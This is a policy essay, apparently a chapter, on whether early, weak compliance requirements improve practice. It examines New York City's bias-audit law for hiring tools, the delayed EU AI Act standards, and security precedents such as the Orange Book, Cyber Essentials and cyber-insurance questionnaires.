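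It would also be hard to tell whether a scorecard had caused a gain, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, whereas Berg, Heeb and Kölbel had thousands of companies to compare. If each developer's score typically moves 15 points up or down in a year for reasons unrelated to the scorecard, the average of ten developers would move by up to 9 points in 19 years out of 20. A gain of 5 points would therefore not show that the score had changed anybody's behaviour. Even a larger gain could reflect a new law or a demand from customers.

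If the ESG evidence applies to AI, a scorecard should produce the fastest gains on easy items, such as publishing a safety policy or naming a responsible executive. Those gains may be worth having, but checking whether a developer's products had improved would require a measure that the developer could not raise by publishing another document. Sharkey and Bromley, for example, used pounds of toxic emissions to check the effect of KLD's grades. For hiring tools, the measure could be the gap in results between paired CVs that the vendors have not seen. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on a rating may "hit the target" and "miss the point". An AI developer whose contracts depend on a score would face the same temptation.

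## Two laws that arrived before their methods

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, when auditing such software was a new trade and nobody had settled which data an audit should use. The European Union's AI Act also covers hiring tools, among many other systems, but relies on technical standards to spell out its duties for high-risk systems. The standards ran late, and the EU moved to postpone the duties. Both New York's decision to go ahead and the EU's move to wait had drawbacks.

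### Whom New York's law covers

The New York City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the detailed rules to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which postponed the start twice and finished the rules in April 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless they make sure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

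The legal duties fall on employers and not on the vendor that built the tool, mainly because a city has power over local employers and little over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, so they usually lack the data the auditor needs.

The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers rent vendor C's hiring tool. One gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and experience and a writing test 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and experience 40%. Only the first needs an audit, though both use the same software.

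*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants who advance. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. Both figures are reported by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

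If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.84 (42% divided by 50%), just above the four-fifths rule of thumb. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing the figure, and could keep using the tool under this law. Other anti-discrimination laws, enforced by other agencies, would still apply.

Suppose another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The rules require the auditor to leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. Including them could change the result considerably, depending on their sex.

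| Who the 40 were | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| 20 men and 20 women, with 5 of each advancing | 55 of 120 | 47 of 120 | 0.85 |
| 10 men, who advanced, and 30 women, who did not | 60 of 110 | 42 of 130 | 0.59 |
| 10 women, who advanced, and 30 men, who did not | 50 of 130 | 52 of 110 | 0.81, with men behind |

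The last two rows are extreme, and the truth is probably closer to the second. Still, the published 0.84 is compatible with a serious gap. Only 25% of the 40 advanced, compared with 46% of everyone else. The tool may mark people down for leaving boxes blank, but the audit doesn't have to check for this.

Missing data of this kind is normal in real audits. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, found that 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. For audits that reported how many applicants were missing this data, the researchers calculated how low each impact ratio could be. If all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had a similar mix of groups to the known applicants, 28% could have been. The researchers recommend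 that auditors publish such ranges and calculate selection rates for people who did not disclose their sex or race.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. Among 391 employers, *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

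It is tempting to call this a compliance rate of about 5%, but nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has decided not to publish it.
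- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It published the material somewhere the students did not find.

Outsiders can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. One employer published an audit but put a long disclaimer in front of it, arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

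An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. The city could fine it at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination suit could cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

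In the published reports that the Cornell study collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. The obvious explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, but Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove this with their data.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year, included audits posted by vendors, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the Cornell study's result because each audit contains many ratios. The Cornell study's 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are spread randomly, about half of all reports of that size will contain at least one.

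Some low ratios are also weak evidence of bias. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so in an audit of 1,000 applicants a group of 20 can stay in. If the tool treats everybody alike and advances half of all applicants, chance alone would still give that group a ratio below 0.8 about 13% of the time. The 2% rule removes the worst of this noise, but it also leaves the smallest groups without a ratio. Most of the ratios missing from the Cornell reports were for Indigenous groups.

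### The data behind the ratios

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting them because the city keeps no public register. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, so the old figures were lost unless someone had saved them. For 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool was used for.

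Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The rules also allow test data where there are too few real records, and 16% of reports used it. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so every impact ratio comes out near 1, however the tool treats real applicants. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group, and an auditor could have written these reports without access to the tool.

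The rules also let employers that use the same tool pool their data. Suppose a pool contains 50,000 applicants, half of them women, and one employer contributed 200. At that employer, 50% of the men and 25% of the women advanced, a ratio of 0.5. At the others, 50% of the men and 45% of the women advanced. The pooled ratio is 0.90, and the employer with the 0.5 ratio can post the pooled result as its own audit. Pooling is a reasonable way to deal with small samples, but it hides differences between employers, which choose their own cut-offs.

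Pooling also makes reports hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found that several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. The pooling rule may explain this. Readers could not tell from the reports how much of the data came from the company named on each one.

#### Half the applicants, or the top tenth

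Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the law uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and the impact ratio compares these rates. An earlier draft of the rules used the average score, and the department's switch to the median delayed auditors and gave them extra work.

Gerchick and colleagues object that employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 255 men and 245 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96, close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, who are 65 men and 35 women, the ratio is 0.54. The law requires the first ratio, even though the second reflects applicants' actual chances of an interview.

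A better rule would require auditors to calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses. An employer that changes its cut-off from job to job would need several ratios, which is why Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report gaps at every point in the range of scores. Auditors could have done this in 2023, because finding the top tenth of a list of scores takes the same skills as finding its median.

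Auditors applied even the simple definition of an impact ratio inconsistently. The ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

One auditor went beyond what the law required and declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing verdict. This comes close to audit-washing, and the law sets no official standard that readers could use to check the auditor's verdict.

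### What the auditors said

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had worked with the law, most of them providers of audits or related services. The biggest practical problem they described was getting data. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor holds the records, and vendors cited trade secrets, applicants' privacy and non-disclosure agreements as reasons not to share them. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit required.

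The rules gave auditors wide discretion over how to use the data they received. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". Although the rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, interviewees reported that auditors often inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. An audit based on that assumption can't detect unequal treatment of women, since nobody knows which applicants were women.

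The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some did the audit, some advised on repairs afterwards, and some certified that another auditor had worked properly. A few refused the title of auditor because they wanted to give advice, which they thought an independent auditor should not do, but others saw no conflict. Some employers had a different department of the same company do the audit and called that independent.

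As in Gujarat before the trial, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has to repeat the calculation. New York's law is looser about auditors' qualifications and mainly requires that they have no financial stake in the outcome. The interviewees who admitted these weaknesses are more believable because they were describing their own trade, but we can't infer from 17 volunteers how common the bad practices are.

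### The city's own checks

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In those two years the department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, Hoodline (2026) reports. This may be partly because complaints were misrouted. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

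The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, on issues such as the auditor's independence, the data, and where the company had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated them. The Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

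The sample also makes employers look better than they are, because the department took the 32 names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The department could find faulty reports this way, but not employers that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate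 fully all the cases the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations, though its investigations were unlikely to find such evidence. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement.

Employers have more reason to worry about enforcement than they did in 2024. In May 2026 a bill in the City Council proposed an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes his strategy as stressing the enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has increased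 the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But if the department waits for complaints, enforcement will still depend on applicants noticing violations that most of them cannot see.

### What New York got for its trouble

Without Local Law 144, there would be almost no public figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the scattered reports into an open dataset that others can check and extend. Every fault described above was found because the law required employers to publish information. The law also created paid work for auditors. Eleven audit firms produced the 44 reports, and a few of them produced most.

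The law also had some effect inside companies. One auditor said the audit got clients thinking about responsible AI and gave them a single document describing their system, which staff could discuss. At least one employer stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers pause, measure their results, and ask whether they need the tool at all. Nobody can say whether hiring became fairer. An auditor in the interviews saw the law as a first attempt that was bound to be poor.

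Most of its failures came from questions that lawmakers could have settled in 2021: which tools count, which data to use, what to do about missing applicants, where to file the report, and who checks it. Few came from missing science, since dividing one selection rate by another is simple arithmetic. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file the audit with the city before they start using a tool. An employer without an audit would then be visibly missing from a list.

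*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different approaches later state laws have taken. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, which is closer to an outcome requirement. It has also required employers to tell employees when they use AI, though in June the state postponed its rules on these notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues, so a weak test could still help an employer, much as any reasonable-looking harassment policy helped employers in the civil rights cases.

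### How the AI Act uses standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks, govern its data, keep logs, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The data must be representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The Act does not specify what error rate is appropriate for a CV filter or how representative the data must be.

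European product law has long dealt with this by having legislators write the general requirements and ask standards bodies to write the technical detail. For AI, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations. Committees draft a standard, national members comment and vote, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard is then "harmonised".

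A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance another way has to make the whole argument itself. Neither a draft standard nor ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives this presumption.

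For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system and signs the declaration. Vendor C could therefore apply the standard, declare that it complies, and gain the presumption of conformity without an outside assessor seeing its tool. If the standard only requires C to test for bias and record the result, the gap of 4 percentage points would remain. If the standard sets a limit on the gap, the committee will have made a political choice about fairness that the legislators left open.

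#### Why the standards were late

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, and the first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, did so only at the end of October 2025.

Part of the delay came from the procedure, which requires national delegations to agree. The request also went out before legislators had agreed the final text of the Act. The harder problem was that existing international standards did not fit. Under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation sets its own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights. No existing standard has a pass mark for bias that a committee could copy.

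#### The postponement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. The duties for uses such as hiring would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the latest start date would be 2 August 2028.

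In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to keep those two dates but make them fixed. The start date would no longer depend on a committee, but the standards would no longer be guaranteed to be ready by then. For a hiring tool, the agreed date is 16 months later than the original.

The EU still let its duties for developers of general-purpose models start in August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice in place of a harmonised standard. If the standards bodies fail to produce standards, the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

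### What each choice costs

An early audit may be useless, but waiting leaves applicants with an untested tool. Which is worse depends on how often an early audit leads a vendor to fix something.

Suppose Europe has 500 hiring tools like vendor C's, and each screens 100,000 applicants over the 16 months, half of them women. With a gap of 4 percentage points, each tool turns away 2,000 women who would have advanced if women had advanced at the same rate as men. Auditing all 500 tools at €40,000 each costs €20 million. If one vendor in ten then closes the gap, 100,000 more women advance, at a cost of €200 per additional woman. If only one in a hundred does, the cost is €2,000 per additional woman. If vendors use a useless audit that looks clean to win more customers, the audits make things worse.

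New York could have measured that repair rate, since employers had to publish a report every year. But its law does not require anyone to record what changed after an audit, and only 13 of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 were followed by one for 2024. Three years after the first audits, the repair rate is therefore still unknown, though it is the most important number for Europe's decision.

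Waiting also does harm if companies come to expect another postponement. A vendor that spent money to be ready for August 2026 is now worse off than a rival that did nothing, and has less reason to prepare for the next deadline. American carmakers in the 1970s had to show their efforts to comply before they got a postponement, but the EU gave one to every provider without requiring this.

The EU may still get a much better requirement. If the standards specify the data, the cut-off and the treatment of missing applicants, an applicant will learn more from a European audit in 2028 than from any New York audit now. The 16 months will then have been worth it. An imperfect early rule might have made this outcome harder to reach, since vendors and auditors who had built a business on the first method would have defended it in the committee.

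Lawmakers could also have divided the duties. A provider can keep logs, save its training records and enter its tool in a public register without a harmonised standard. The EU could have kept the August 2026 date for these duties and postponed only those that need a measurement, such as accuracy. Britain's plan to build up assessors in stages follows a similar logic. New York could have required a register of every hiring tool in use, including those that employers consider exempt, showing how much weight the employer gives each tool's score. Researchers could then at least count the employers that ought to have published an audit.

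## Did paper compliance become better practice over time?

New York has enforced its bias-audit law for only three years, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to start, so it is too early to judge from either law whether weak requirements improve over time. Computer security has older examples. The American government began grading the security of commercial computers in the 1980s, insurers were sending out security questionnaires by 2008, and Britain has certified basic security since 2014. Some of these schemes can be checked against known software flaws, insurance claims and data breaches.

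In most such comparisons, if certified companies suffer fewer attacks, the certificate may have made them safer, or safer companies may have been more likely to get certified. The second possibility, called selection, can make a useless certificate look effective. The Gujarat trial dealt with it by choosing plants at random, but nobody did that for the security schemes.

### A book of grades for computers

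In the late 1960s the American military wanted computers that could keep secrets while many people used them at once, including people without security clearance. A panel of experts advised that no existing technology could do this. The government funded research prototypes for much of the next decade, then decided to write criteria and grade the products that computer companies already sold, instead of building secure systems itself. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) tells this history. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for developing secure software.

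A new centre at the National Security Agency published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. They had seven classes, from D, for minimal protection, up to A1.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, a log of who did what, no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
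| B2 | Labels throughout a more carefully structured system | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test fully | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical checking of the design | 4 |

The counts are Lipner's, and some products appear more than once because their makers had several versions evaluated.

The important boundary is between C2 and B1, because B1 added the protection the military wanted most. In a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. In a B1 system, the computer attaches a label such as "Secret" to the file and enforces the rules even against the owner. It also stops a program that has read secret data from writing it into a file that people with lower clearance can open.

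The centre's staff expected vendors to get their existing products through evaluation at C2, add labels for B1, which the staff called "mandatory access control training wheels", and then build the systems the staff cared about, at B2 and above. They assumed that customers would want labels and that vendors would rush to supply them, much as supporters of early AI requirements expect demand to lead to methods for meeting them.

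By the end of 1990, vendors had completed 20 evaluations. Only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above, and both had grown out of research the government helped fund.

#### Why so few products qualified

Few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consultancy. Commercial customers had no use for labels, and even the military struggled with them. The Naval Research Laboratory studied a message system built on the same model and found it almost unusable. Making such systems usable required exceptions to the rules, which weakened the guarantee.

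Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft named real products as examples for each class, but the published book left them out, so evaluators had to interpret the text without them. In the case of RACF, an IBM security product, the criteria were clear and evaluators applied them to a real weakness. The draft had listed RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it got only C1, reportedly because it let new files contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the computer too much, but a competitor had included it and got C2.

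Other cases were less clear. C2 required access controls on "named objects", and vendors argued with evaluators about whether these included the channels programs use to pass messages to each other. Their online discussion ran to more than 2,500 entries. In one from 1988, "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

The book required little design documentation at C2 and B1. By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more, because without it they could not understand the systems well enough to judge them. Vendors hired people to write documents for the evaluators, but their own developers did not use those documents to build the systems. Michael Power described the same shift of attention in auditing generally, from the work itself to records that an auditor can check.

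Computing also changed, as offices soon began connecting their machines. Marvin Schaefer, a contributor to the book, writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. A good grade for one computer revealed little about a network.

### "C2 by '92"

Few products reached the higher classes, so the centre set a lower target. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems within five years.

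Vendors completed 30 evaluations between 1984 and 1992 and 46 in the next six years, including 17 in 1994. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so a government buyer would have had trouble finding an unevaluated commercial one. Lipner thinks the policy largely worked. The features it required, such as file permissions, are common today.

The government had enough purchasing power to get vendors to add features to products they sold to everybody, but not enough to sustain a separate product that only it wanted, as a B2 system would have been. For an AI buyer, a log of an agent's actions is like C2 because other customers want it too, while a special version of a model that only one ministry would use is like B2.

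It is harder to say whether C2 caused the improvement. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the features anyway, and he has no comparison group. Foreign operating systems might serve as one, because only American vendors could have their products evaluated under the Orange Book. If foreign systems gained the same features at the same time, the Orange Book probably deserves little credit. The comparison would cover only a few years, though, because European governments soon set up their own evaluations.

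The evidence on whether evaluated products were safer is less favourable to the scheme. In the late 1990s an industry grew up around finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. They should have done better even if evaluation had no effect, because vendors with security staff were better able to get through the process. But popular products attract more attackers, which could have hidden a modest benefit.

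The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and its European rival around the end of the 1990s. At first it required the same extensive design documents. By 2005 some of the national bodies running it doubted that it worked, and members eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on those documents had brought no benefit. Members now specify a narrow set of security features and the tests for them. In 2014 the American body announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

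Better practice did replace the paperwork, but it took about thirty years. Lipner counts cooperation between countries and vendors' greater awareness of security as benefits. He thinks these benefits did not justify the effort that researchers and vendors put into labels that customers did not want, documents that developers did not need and features that nobody used.

### Five controls for small firms

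Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate, launched in June 2014, has a narrower aim. It is meant to stop common attacks over the internet by people using tools that anyone can get. It has five groups of controls:

- firewalls
- secure settings on computers and network devices
- limits on what each user can access
- protection against malware
- prompt installation of security updates

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a company answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. The UK government has required the certificate for some central contracts since 2014, and Hewlett-Packard made its British suppliers, about 600 small and medium-sized firms, get it too.

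#### Testing the controls against known flaws

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports what they describe as the first evaluation of whether the controls work. They drew 200 software flaws at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public catalogue over two years, and studied four small and medium-sized British firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel. They used interviews and reviews of each firm's systems to work out which flaws could affect it. Two researchers then judged independently whether the five controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each one.

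Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one of the firms. The controls dealt fully with 95 (69%), partly with 40 (29%) and not at all with two. Of the 40 partial cases, 38 depended on a software or hardware maker releasing a fix for the firm to install. Installing updates helped most often, and limiting users' access least often.

This is good evidence that the list contains useful controls, but not that certified firms are safer. Nobody attacked the firms, and the researchers assumed that each one followed the guidance almost perfectly, which they point out a certified firm may not do. They also left out phishing, dishonest staff and attackers who target a particular company.

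DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites an earlier report of the same research as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit from the internet. That figure appears to include vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigated. They fully mitigated just over two thirds. Purchasing staff could easily misread the 99% as the chance that a certified supplier will escape an attack, which the researchers did not measure.

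#### What certified companies reported

For DSIT's evaluation, the consultants Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had it. Among the certificate's users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them, and 71% said the scheme had made their organisation take security more seriously. Interviewees said certification had exposed gaps they had not known about.

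The comparison group weakens some of these results. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their understanding of security as those that had. The consultants suspect overconfidence. They may be right, but if so, the confidence of certified organisations is also weak evidence. Certified organisations were more worried about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those never certified. Certification may have taught them about the risk, or worried organisations may be more likely to get certified.

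Users of the scheme thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate. If so, the scheme mainly certified what companies were doing anyway. The consultants doubt this, partly because of the interviews. They considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, which would have reduced selection bias, but they compared certified organisations with uncertified ones instead, partly because it was quicker.

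The survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security, but not Cyber Essentials. The sample is small, but 42% of these organisations (about 22) said they met only some of the five groups of controls in Cyber Essentials. A company can have a certified system for managing security and still not install updates promptly. ISO/IEC 42001 is the same kind of standard for AI, so one would expect similar gaps between having an AI management system and testing for bias.

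#### Eighty per cent fewer claims

The most impressive figure for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. The evaluation quotes a finding by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's security agency, that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the government put the figure at 92% and presented it as proof that the scheme works.

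Selection alone could produce a gap of 80%. Suppose careful firms have a 0.5% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 6% chance, and the certificate has no effect. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 40% of the others are, then about 0.8% of certified firms and 3.8% of the others will claim each year, so certified firms would claim 80% less often. This requires careless firms to be twelve times as likely to claim as careful ones, which seems a lot. The controls do block many known flaws, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But it could easily explain half, and neither the 80% nor the 92% figure comes with the information needed to tell.

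The government's own contract rule allows a better test, because it led organisations to certify for a reason other than being unusually careful. In the survey, 35% of users gave it as their main reason for first getting certified. An insurer that knew why each client had certified could take those that did so because a contract required it, and compare the change in their claims with the change among similar clients that never bid for such contracts. If their claims fell by anything like 80%, that would answer most of the sceptics' objections to this scheme.

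The rule has produced more certificates. The monthly number rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. But attackers have broken into well-known British organisations that held a certificate at the time.

### What insurers asked, and what they learned

A cyber-insurance policy typically covers costs such as restoring data after an attack or dealing with a leak of customers' records. Before offering one, an insurer sends the company an application form with questions about its security. For larger clients, the insurer often follows up with interviews or a visit.

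Insurers' early questions covered some topics much more often than others. In 24 forms that British and American insurers and brokers used between 2008 and 2016, 23 asked about protection against malware, 22 about compliance with laws and similar obligations, and 19 about backups. None asked whether the company kept lists of its devices and software. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that ranks security measures by priority, ranked those lists first and second, because a company cannot update a computer it does not know it has. Only one form mentioned administrators' special access rights, and only for social media accounts.

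Insurers may have had different interests from their clients. A policy usually lasts a year, so insurers care most about measures that work quickly. They also focus on the losses they cover, which rarely included damage to a client's reputation or the theft of its designs. A company that treated the application form as its security plan would have neglected risks the insurer did not cover. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, looked at application forms again some years later and still found gaps, particularly on responding to incidents and recovering from them.

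#### Matching answers with claims

For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, matched clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the incident rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

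| What the company said it did | Ratio | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses software that enforces secure settings on its systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aims to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
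| Requires multi-factor login for remote access | 1.25 | – |
| Requires it for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | – |
| Requires it for the most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 | – |
| Requires it in all three cases | 1.44 | – |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It was one of the three controls that insurers asked about most, along with software that watches each computer for attacks and tighter control of powerful accounts. In Marsh McLennan's data, it was much less strongly linked to fewer incidents than enforcing secure settings was, and the link was strongest among companies that used it in all three cases. Insurers had set their priorities by expert opinion, and these data gave them a chance to correct those priorities.

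The analysts write as if the ratios measured how much each control reduces attacks, but some of them probably don't. Companies that required multi-factor login for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that did not, probably because companies with more to steal are both more likely to require it and more likely to be attacked.

The results for the two questions about fixing flaws suggest the same thing. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so fixing them quickly should help more, yet the ratio for high-severity flaws is larger. A company that aims to fix even the lesser flaws within a week is probably well run in other ways. The analysts looked at each control separately, so each ratio includes the benefit of everything else such companies tend to do.

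The largest ratio may also be the least reliable, because only 4% of companies answered "no" to the question about secure settings. If 1,000 companies had replied, that would be 40. If the others had a 5% incident rate, a ratio of 5.58 would mean that about 11 of the 40 had incidents. If four of those 11 had avoided an incident, the ratio would have been 3.5.

Still, the exercise is more useful than most evidence on AI questionnaires. It cannot show whether a control reduces claims or whether the companies that adopt it were already less likely to make them. An insurer does not always need to know, because an answer that reliably predicts claims helps set prices even if the control does nothing. A company deciding which controls to spend money on does need to know whether they work.

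#### From "do you have it?" to "how much of it?"

Marsh updated the research two years later. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of companies that said they used software to watch individual computers for attacks rose from 82% to 91%, and the share that said they had a target time for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. This looks like the improvement that supporters of early requirements predict, although a company can set a target and regularly miss it.

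A yes-or-no question does little to distinguish companies when 90% of them answer "yes". Marsh's newer questions ask how far a company has taken each control. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers covered by the monitoring software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. Companies using phishing-resistant multi-factor login were 9% less likely to have a breach than those using other kinds. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, even though rehearsals mainly prepare them for the aftermath. Adriko and Nurse had found that application forms neglected this subject.

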